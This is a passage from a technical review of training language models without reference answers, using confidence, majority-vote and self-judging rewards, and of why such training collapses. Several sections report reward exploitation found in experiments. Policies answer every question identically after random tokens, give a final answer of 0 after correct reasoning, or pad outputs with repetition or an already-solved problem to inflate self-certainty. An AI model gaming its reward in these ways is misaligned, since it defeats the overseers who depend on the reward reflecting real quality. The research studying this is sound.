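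The confidence rewards did beat random ones in both of those experiments, so they carry some information. They can also work without contamination. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data with the test questions removed. About ten updates on a single unlabelled question improved it in mathematics, logic and programming. A model can't learn much mathematics from one question without its answer, so the paper describes the effect as reshaping the model's probabilities rather than as learning. An earlier version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), warns that reducing entropy beyond a certain point may make the reasoning worse.

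### Beyond mathematics

If confidence rewards mostly bring out what a model can already do, they should help on all tasks where the model's confidence reasonably predicts the quality of its answers, and only on those. The few tests on other kinds of task are broadly consistent with this.

Intuitor's clearest success is in instruction following. On AlpacaEval, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 4.5% to 12.8%, while training with correct maths answers raised it to 8.5%. The base model was learning to behave like an assistant, which is the sort of change we would expect from the format results. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct already behaved like one, and its win rate rose only from 11.1% to 12.4%, a smaller gain than from training with correct answers.

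Agarwal and colleagues tested a task where they expected confidence to be a poor guide to correctness. The model reads some statements about a person's values and predicts how that person would judge a new situation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterwards. The researchers suspect that the model has learned coarse generalisations about what people value and is confident in them regardless of whose judgement it is predicting.

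On GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, RENT raised the average score of its six models by 8.4 points, but the format reward alone accounts for 5.6 of those points. Five of the six models started below the 25% expected from random guessing.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a much larger gain on general knowledge. Its method, EMPO, lowers the entropy over the meanings of the sampled answers instead of over their tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, but Zhao and colleagues measured the same base model at 49.7% before any training, using the benchmark's own prompt. Although the two evaluations may differ in other ways too, the simplest reading is that the base model could already answer the questions and that most of the 18-point gain came from overcoming its poor response to a particular prompt. If so, the gain doesn't contradict Intuitor's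 flat results.

If self-certainty tracks quality, the most self-certain of many attempts should beat an average attempt, which can be tested without training a model. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ran this test with 64 attempts per question, or 32 for programming. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, self-certainty picked answers that were 2.6 points better than average on logic puzzles and 1.5 points better on a maths competition, but 3.2 points worse on tasks where the model acts as an agent. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the pattern nearly reversed, with a gain of 2.1 points on the agent tasks and losses on everything else, including 6.5 points on the maths competition. Both models had already been through extensive reasoning training. For models like these, self-certainty seems to be a weak indicator of which answer is right, so they would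 learn little from a reward based on it.

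## Majority voting and models that judge their own answers

The most common answer among several attempts is right more often than a single attempt. When He and colleagues applied majority voting to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths competition test, accuracy rose from 33.2% with two attempts per question to 49.9% with 64. Majority-vote training uses the most common answer as the label, so it needs no reference answers. Another kind of training loop also needs none, because the model grades its own outputs in words.

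### The most common answer as the label

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote as a reward in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. They trained each model on the questions of a test, without the answers, and then measured it on the same test. The policy writes 64 responses to each question, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for each response whose answer matches the most common one and 0 for the others.

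The earlier question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3, and the correct answer is 14. If eight samples give 14 three times, 13 twice, and 12, 15 and 94 once each, the vote picks 14. The three correct samples then get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77, the same as with a perfect verifier. If 13 had three votes and 14 had two, the program would reward the three samples that answered 13 and lower the probability of the two correct ones.

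The table shows Zuo and colleagues' results as percentages before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

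The gains in mathematics were large, including for Llama, which hardly improved under the entropy reward. On MATH-500, training on votes did nearly as well as training on the same test questions with their correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on maths tests it had not trained on. Gains were much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, the only multiple-choice test.

Some of the improvement again comes from how the model presents its answers. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on medium-difficulty ones, which is hard to explain if its mathematical ability was the limit. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, under a cap of 3,072. Training cut them to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. On the hardest level, where presentation should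 matter least, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

He and colleagues found that a single attempt by the trained 7B model was right 68.1% of the time, while a vote over 1,024 attempts by the untrained model reached only 50.8%. (They give the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) Presentation is a less convincing explanation for this result, because a large vote should cope with attempts that ramble or omit the answer, as long as enough others finish. Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement beyond the initial votes to repeating the vote throughout training, so that a better policy supplies better labels.

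### Can a wrong vote still teach?

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this the "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Even when the vote produced a wrong label, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

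This explanation is weaker than it seems, because an update can push the policy towards a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose that two of the eight samples in the example give the wrong answer 13 and the other six give six different wrong answers. The vote rewards only the two samples that say 13, so six of the eight rewards, or 75%, are correct. The true label would give every sample a reward of 0 and leave the policy unchanged, but the vote gives the two samples that say 13 an advantage of 1.73 each. The method more likely succeeds because the questions with correct labels teach habits that carry over to the rest, while the wrong labels push the policy towards mistakes that are unrelated to one another.

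*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from a wrong label as the distance between the list of advantages the true label would produce and the list the vote produces. With two votes for 13 and no correct sample, the distance is 2.83. When 13 beats the correct answer, 14, by three votes to two, the distance is 4.81, because the update also discourages the correct samples. Correcting the labels with the largest distances improved training more than correcting randomly chosen ones did.

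They also compared three runs on each of three Qwen3 models. Training on majority-vote labels improved accuracy at first and then made it fall steeply, while training on the true labels caused no such fall. The third run used the majority-vote labels but dropped every question on which the vote was wrong, and performance stayed stable. Wrong labels were therefore the main cause of the decline. The share of correct labels began to fall before accuracy did.

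Dropping the wrong votes requires knowing the answers, so it can help identify the problem but can't fix it in practice. They therefore trained small classifiers to predict which votes were unreliable and obtained true labels for 20% of the questions. The models then did consistently better than with TTRL and came much closer to the results of training with every label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses outside evidence, checking answers with tools to address the same problem of a popular wrong answer gaining votes each round.

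### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward, which they call self-rewarded training (SRT), on ordinary training sets instead of test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, sampling 32 responses to each of 16 questions per step, and measured average accuracy on three maths competitions not in the training data.

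Early in training, SRT improved about as fast as training on labelled correct answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy on all three training sets: MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems. Its best accuracy matched that of the labelled runs on MATH and AIME. On DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the labelled run's eventual accuracy. SRT's accuracy then collapsed, while the labelled run kept improving slowly. The MATH run also collapsed if training went beyond two passes through the data.

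The collapse coincided with a sudden rise in the reward. Afterward, the policy wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. It is a clear case of reward exploitation without a trained judge.

In other experiments, models kept reasoning correctly but gave the wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculates that dissolving 68.4 grams of sucrose in 100 grams of water gives the required concentration, but its final answer is 0. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and also answers 0. Both responses earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports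 the same final 0 after correct reasoning in mathematics. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the failure. A likelihood reward would have penalised it if the reference answer became improbable after the reasoning trace.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked well. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to choose the stopping point.
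- Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. They could pick these questions without answers, by how large a share of the votes the winner received, and the result was comparable to labelled training on the whole set.
- Taking all the votes from the untrained model and then leaving the labels fixed kept training stable, with about the same accuracy as SRT.

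The last result is the most informative. Fixed labels contain mistakes, but the policy can't change them, so it no longer earns a high reward by answering 0 to everything. Reference answers give the same protection. The result also fits poorly with Zuo and colleagues' view that repeated voting is a main source of the gains, since in this experiment it mostly added instability.

In *Co-rewarding*, the votes still change as the policy trains, but the label for each question comes from the policy's answers to a rephrased version. This made training more stable than voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both together. It doesn't remove the incentive to give every question the same answer, because a policy that always answers 0 also answers 0 to the rephrased questions, so its answers match the labels. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time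 Reinforcement Learning* still described the field as lacking a formal account of when the votes are reliable.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Voting requires a program to decide when two answers are the same. EMPO, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, extends voting to answers in words by grouping them by meaning. The policy writes several responses, and the program compares each final answer with one member of each existing group, starting a new group if none matches. The reward for a response is the fraction of all responses that fall in its group.

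Suppose 12 responses fall into groups of six, four and two. Under EMPO, responses in these groups earn 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 respectively, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0.89, −0.45 and −1.79. A majority vote would give the first group an advantage of 1 and the others −1. EMPO therefore penalises a strong runner-up less, and that answer may well be correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that voting for a single winner discards most of the information in the samples. EMPO also skips questions whose answers are very scattered or nearly unanimous, partly to limit exploitation.

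For mathematics, EMPO groups answers using simple text rules. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, while GRPO with correct answers reached 46.8%. On questions from many subjects, EMPO scored 50.1% on MMLU-Pro against GRPO's 54.5% at 7 billion parameters, and 58.8% against 59.6% at 14 billion. Five worked examples in the prompt brought the untrained 7B model to 46.8%, which supports the earlier reading that most of EMPO's gain at this size came from overcoming a poor response to the prompt. EMPO's developers reach a similar view. On maths tests, the untrained model caught up with the EMPO model when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per question, which suggests that EMPO makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new abilities.

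For answers in words, EMPO needs another model to group them, and its developers use the judge that Ma and colleagues trained. They give the judge two of the policy's answers, one in place of the reference, and ask whether they are equivalent. They argue that the method remains unsupervised because the judge is never given the correct answer. It does avoid labels, but a policy could still gain by writing answers that the judge wrongly treats as equivalent, because answers in larger groups get higher rewards. An earlier version that used a weaker grouping model with 300 million parameters had frequent reward exploitation.

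The "free-form" questions were also easy to group. The developers removed any question that had a reference answer longer than 128 characters or contained the word "prove" or "proof". The program compared only the final answers.

Essays and advice have no short final answer to compare. Suppose a client asks for a letter on whether a promise is enforceable, and the policy writes 12 letters. If the grouping model compares the full letters, it will probably put each in its own group. Every letter then earns 1/12, and the policy learns nothing. If the model compares only the conclusions, nine letters might say "unenforceable" and earn 0.75 each, including one that cites an invented case and one that would confuse the client. Voting can't separate good letters from bad ones within a group, even though the differences between them account for most of the value of advice. It would also reward an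 unusual but better letter less than the conventional ones.

### A model that scores its own replies

Written self-judgement avoids the need for agreement, because the model can assess each reply separately. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the standard version of the loop at Meta and New York University, more than a year before most of the work on voting. They began with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to judge replies. Each round then had four steps:

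1. A separate, fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote new instructions.
2. The model being trained wrote four replies to each instruction.
3. The same model scored each reply out of 5, three times over, and the program averaged the scores. The scoring prompt awarded a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The program paired the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, dropped ties, and trained the model to prefer the better one.

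The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The first round produced about 4,000 pairs and the second about 7,000.

In the table, win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4. Agreement is how often the model ranked two replies in the same order as people did.

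| Training so far | Win rate (%) | Agreement with people (%) | GSM8K (%) | Reply length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written replies and judging examples | 9.9 | 78.7 | 60.3 | 1.0 |
| One self-judged round | 15.4 | 80.4 | 59.3 | 1.4 |
| Two self-judged rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 57.7 | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, and in their own blind comparisons on 50 instructions, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models. The evidence is thin for their claim that the model became a better judge too, which would let each round of training improve the next. A model trained only on the human-written replies agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples, which came from human rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added 3.0, so most of the improvement in judging came from human data.

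The growing length of the replies is a concern because GPT-4 tends to favour longer replies, and a scoring prompt that awards points for coverage may also reward length. The training reward and the test score could therefore have risen together without an equal improvement in quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with apparent quality and leave open whether reward exploitation occurs in their loop. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With a different five-point prompt, the model trained only on human-written replies agreed with people 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%.

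Yuan and colleagues found that the loop did not improve win rate on mathematics and logic, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. To address this weakness, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make a model's different internal ways of scoring a reply agree. Agreement should make the scores less noisy, but two scores from the same weights can still share a mistake.

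A more recent theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), gives guarantees for repeated self-rewarding when the reward is the log-probability of the reply under the current policy. This is the sequence-level confidence reward from the previous section and involves no written judgement. Under the paper's training objective, a reply twice as probable as another should become four times as probable after one round. The guarantees therefore apply to a loop that strengthens the model's existing preferences, and don't show that a model can usefully grade its own written work.

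### When judging adds information

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that helps to predict whether such a loop can work. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of model $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the same model's answers after reweighting them by its own verdicts, for instance by keeping only those it accepts. The generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

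If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy on the accepted answers is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If 40% of a model's answers are correct ($p = 0.4$), and it accepts 80% of its correct answers ($a = 0.8$) and 40% of its wrong ones ($b = 0.4$), filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 points. If it accepts 80% of both correct and wrong answers, the gap is zero, however strict or detailed its verdicts look. If it accepts 60% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, accuracy falls to 31%, and training on the accepted answers would make the model worse.

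Self-judging therefore adds information only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which usually means checking an answer is easier than producing it. In the earlier partial-pressure example, the wrong answer passes the easy check because its two pressures add up to the total. Spotting the mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 responses per question from models in several families. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B got some questions right but had no positive gap under nearly every method of judging. The gap was more reliably positive for larger models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. With some methods of judging, the gap grew with pretraining compute, once the researchers adjusted for each model's room for improvement. Most models showed no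 gap on factual recall, where they have little to check an answer against except the memory that produced it.

When they repeated the loop, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and larger models did not take longer. The answers also became less varied. These results are the best evidence that such loops stall, and they are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' steady progress, since that work ran only two self-judged rounds.

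### Self-checking on arithmetic puzzles

He and colleagues chose Countdown, a task on which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is 25 + 4 × 6, which takes some search to find but only two operations to check.

They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression was valid, and earned the reward if it answered "true". At both sizes, this gave higher accuracy on 1,000 held-out puzzles than an entropy-based reward, the log-probability of the model's own output.

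Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dipped, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the judge. It then recovered and settled above 0.5. This is only limited evidence that the rewards were reliable, because a judge that approved everything would also be right more than half the time once most of the answers were correct. True accuracy is better evidence, and it kept rising throughout, whereas under majority voting it eventually fell while the reward rose.

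The results also depended on the judge's instructions. One prompt was a short checklist. The other told the model not to solve the puzzle itself, to reject anything that wasn't an arithmetic expression, and to calculate the expression's result. The 1.7B base model improved only with the second prompt, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just above 60% to more than 80%. On any task, a base model that can't follow the checking instructions gives verdicts that carry little information.

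He and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary evidence that self-verification can scale further than rewards based on confidence or agreement. It shows that a model can usefully judge its own work when that work is unusually easy to check. Countdown has a complete list of rules, each testable with a line of arithmetic, and a short program can check an answer against all of them without error. The client's letter has no such list, and checking whether the cited case exists and supports the conclusion, and whether the client will understand the explanation, takes much the same knowledge as writing the letter well.

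## Why confidence rewards help at first and then fail

Rewards based on majority votes or confidence can raise accuracy about as fast as training on correct answers, but the same runs often end with a policy that gets nearly everything wrong. In March 2026, He et al. attributed both the rise and the collapse to sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely under the policy. Sharpening helps on questions where the most likely answer is right and hurts on the others. Their theory explains the early gains well, but the later collapse needs a further explanation.

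### From the leading answer to the only answer

Take a single question, and let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that end in the most common answer. Majority voting gives those outputs a reward $r$ of 1 and all others 0. Suppose training maximises this reward minus a KL penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$. The best possible next policy then has a known form:

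$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $y$ is the whole output, reasoning included, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Before the rescaling, the update multiplies the probability of each output with the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone. The odds of the leading answer therefore grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

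With $\beta = 1$, each ideal update multiplies an answer's odds by 2.72. An answer with a share of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which the first update raises to 1.81, a share of 0.64. The next two updates raise the share to 0.83 and then 0.93, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Real training takes smaller steps in this direction. He and colleagues trained a policy separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per step. At the first step, the most common answer to each problem made up 7% to 15% of the policy's answers. After 50 steps, it made up 98.5% to 99.8%, and the most common answer never changed during training.

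The KL penalty in this derivation measures drift from the current policy, so each update starts where the last one ended. The usual penalty instead measures drift from a frozen copy of the starting model. With that penalty and $\beta = 1$, the share would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 and stay there, because 0.64 is the best trade-off between reward and penalty.

In practice, the frozen copy offers little protection because $\beta$ is so small. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 for Intuitor, which still allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. When He and colleagues added a penalty of this strength to majority voting, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their default runs had no penalty.

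### What the proof assumes

The theorem states that repeated updates take the share of the leading answer all the way to 1. It makes two assumptions:

- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- Its share rises at every step.

The second assumption is too weak as stated. A share could rise forever, from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each rise half the size of the last, and never pass 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the ideal update, and the theorem holds under it. One inequality in the proof is reversed, since progress is slowest when the share is small. The conclusion still holds because a rising share never drops below its starting value, so progress stays above a positive minimum.

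The speed also depends on $\eta$. Once the share is close to 1, each step removes roughly $\eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$ of the remaining gap to 1. With $\beta = 1$, an ideal update ($\eta = 1$) would remove 63% of the gap, while a step that goes a tenth of the way to the ideal update ($\eta = 0.1$) would remove about 6%.

He et al. sketch a similar argument for other rewards. If more probable outputs get higher rewards, training makes those outputs even more probable, which keeps their rewards high. The argument clearly applies when the reward is the probability of the output itself. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply to self-certainty, because an improbable output can be as self-certain as a probable one.

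*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had already described self-improvement as sharpening and analysed how many samples it takes. That number depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to the outputs training is meant to strengthen. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, eight samples will include it less than 1% of the time, and training can't reinforce an answer the model doesn't produce. Majority voting also requires that no other answer is more common, whereas a checker can reward a correct answer that appears only once in eight samples.

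### Why accuracy can rise before it falls

Suppose a policy gives its most common answer 40% of the time on every question, and that answer is right on half of the questions. On the other half, the policy gives the right answer 20% of the time. A single attempt is then right 30% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, the policy always gives the answer that was most common, so it is right 50% of the time. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, even though the policy no longer ever gives the correct answer on half of the questions.

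In this example, accuracy would stay at 50% however long training continued. The theorem therefore explains the early gains and their ceiling, but not a later fall. Accuracy on these questions can fall only if a correct leading answer loses its lead, which the first assumption rules out. That assumption held when He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time. It's less plausible when a model trains on thousands of questions, because they all change the same weights, so an update on one question can alter the leading answer to another. The share of questions with a correct majority fell during training in the large runs by He and colleagues and in those by Wang and colleagues.

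Training on self-certainty can lower accuracy even on a single question. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) construct a policy that writes two tokens. The first is B, C or W, with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and only C is correct. The policy is more certain of its second token after C than after B, and most certain after W. Training on self-certainty first raises the probability of C from 19% to 52%, then lowers it towards zero while average self-certainty keeps rising.

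The reversal happens because C competes mainly with B at first, which scores worse, and then with W, which scores better, once training has made B rare. The example is artificial and proves only that this can happen. But a real policy could plausibly have wrong outputs that are rare at first and make it more certain than right ones do. While those outputs are rare, accuracy can improve.

### How each reward fails

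He and colleagues compared five rewards by training the base version of Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems from the DAPO set. Each batch had 64 problems with eight samples per problem, and they tuned the settings separately for each reward. They tested the trained models on three maths competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem.

Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers in all three competitions. Later, the voting reward kept rising while both the accuracy and the share of rewards that were correct fell. The other rewards failed in different ways:

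- The probability of the whole output led to very short answers. Each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so 20 tokens at a probability of 0.9 each score 0.12, while 200 tokens at 0.95 score 0.00004.
- Token-level entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. If 200 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 and the policy adds 200 repeated ones at 0.02, the average drops to 0.26. The padding improves the score without changing the reasoning.
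- Self-certainty declined slowly, as majority voting did, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data.

The settings strongly affected how soon collapse occurred. Majority voting collapsed within 20 steps when each batch was split into very small pieces with an update on each, whereas a single update per batch was the most stable. He et al. attribute this to stale rewards, because after a few updates the policy differs from the one that produced the samples and votes.

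Taking more samples per problem also made majority voting less stable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. A larger vote identifies the policy's leading answer more reliably, but it also pushes the policy towards that answer more consistently, which speeds up sharpening whether or not the answer is right.

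Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that the limit is fundamental and that better engineering only delays the collapse.

The evidence for this is strong for majority voting and weaker for self-certainty. In the tuning runs, self-certainty stayed stable regardless of the number of samples, but it improved accuracy very little. Some models also train for much longer than others before failing. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of the voting rewards were correct throughout one pass through the training data.

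### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens preferences, He and colleagues ran 25 experiments, each on one randomly chosen MATH-500 problem. The reward was the average log-probability of the output, and each run lasted 100 passes with eight samples per pass. They tracked the policy's answer under greedy decoding.

The greedy answer changed from wrong to right in two of the 25 runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the policy became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

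The two corrections are possible because the greedy answer and the highest-scoring sample can differ. In both runs, the highest-scoring sample was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so training pulled the policy towards the correct answer. In the run that went wrong, the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong.

They then trained, one at a time, on six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. This strengthened the mistakes on those problems, yet the greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. So a policy can gain from sharpening without learning anything correct about the training question. The sample is tiny, though, and the two test problems were the same two that had become right when the policy trained on them directly, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening.

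### Why small training sets survive

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He et al. trained with majority voting on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, running each for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while training on 512 or more did. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

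One might expect the opposite from overfitting, because the policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. He et al. suggest that with a small set, the policy memorises particular answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and more than twice that on 512.

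A simpler mechanism may contribute. On a small training set, the samples soon agree on almost every problem. GRPO then gives them advantages of zero, so training nearly stops, whether or not the answers are correct. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, so the updates continue. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the one about local changes.

A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every majority label was still wrong, but accuracy on two competitions had improved and training had not collapsed. The policy can't have learned the right answers from the labels, so the gains probably came from better-presented answers or from general sharpening. Qwen models also improve under random rewards, and this test had no random-reward run for comparison.

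This result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that dropping every question whose majority answer was wrong prevented collapse. But they trained on the full set of about 17,000 problems, where wrong labels keep producing new updates throughout the run. Wrong labels may do serious damage only when training continues long enough for their effects to spread.

Training set size also helps explain why TTRL worked so well on test questions while the same reward failed on ordinary training sets. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 rose and then stabilised. When they used the full DAPO set with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell. Training on a small set of questions from the intended use therefore looks reasonably safe, but adding more questions won't keep improving the policy.

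### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

If collapse comes sooner for models whose confidence poorly predicts correctness, we might be able to use its timing to identify which models are worth training. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards are correct. At that point, almost all samples agree with the majority answer and are wrong.

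They measured the step at which seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed, and compared it with how much each model improved when trained with correct answers. Models that collapsed later tended to improve more from that training. The collapse step predicted improvement better than the usual alternative, which compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in 256. With settings chosen to cause quick collapse, the seven runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with correct answers.

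Seven models is a small sample, and the steps fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may reflect a difference between two groups of models. Two comparisons also count somewhat against the idea that late collapse indicates a strong model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart.

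He and colleagues also present the measure as needing no correct answers. The model can be trained without them, but calculating the measure as defined requires some, because it depends on what share of the rewards is correct. A labelled sample of the training questions would probably be enough.

The comparison of models also complicates Zhang and colleagues' explanation in *No Free Lunch*, which linked improvement to high initial entropy. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the base model started with higher entropy than the version trained on examples, but it collapsed sooner and performed worse. High initial entropy leaves room to sharpen the policy, but it doesn't make the policy's preferences correct.

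### Does updating the scorer prevent exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about self-certainty. They compared two versions of Intuitor, using 224 outputs per update. A frozen copy of the base model computed each output's self-certainty in one version, and the current policy computed it in the other.

With the frozen scorer, the policy began to exploit the reward at around the 100th update by adding another problem, which it had already solved, after its answer. The outputs suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable with the updated scorer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

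The trick works because self-certainty is averaged over tokens, and adding a familiar solved problem raises the average with many easily predicted tokens. The same weakness led to repetition under the entropy rewards. The current policy computed the reward in those runs, so updating the scorer does not always prevent padding.

The updated scorer may still have helped in this case. A frozen scorer gives the solved problem the same bonus throughout training. If the policy scores its own outputs and becomes more certain of everything it writes, the padded outputs may lose some of their advantage over ordinary ones. This is speculation, since the experiment shows that the two versions behaved differently but not why.

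Lu and colleagues later found that Intuitor can also collapse when the scorer is updated. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with the same KL penalty of 0.005. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also fell to zero as its self-certainty increased.

One of their examples shows a milder stage of failure. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than 284), and then for the sum of the proper divisors of the result. The model calculates that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but leaves 142 out of its list of divisors. It then checks the incomplete list repeatedly and gets the problem wrong. An earlier checkpoint solved the problem with a self-certainty of 93.7, while the later, wrong output scored 101.6.

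The wrong output was also 3,641 tokens long, above the training limit of 3,072. Overlong outputs may therefore account for part of the measured fall to zero. The decline was smaller in another comparison by Lu and colleagues, where Intuitor lost seven points from its peak.

These findings are compatible if one reads the original claim narrowly. In one experiment, a trick that worked on the frozen scorer failed on the updated one. That doesn't show that other tricks would fail too, or that training would stay stable with other models. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison lasted only about 60 updates. The speed of the decline is still hard to explain. The learning rate can't be the whole reason, because Zhao and colleagues used the highest one, ten times that of Lu and colleagues, while He and colleagues used the lowest and saw only a slow decline.

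### Buying some correct answers

The most direct remedy is to obtain correct answers to some of the questions. Wang and colleagues studied this approach in May 2026 and called it reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). Their method, CARE, chooses during training which questions to obtain answers for.

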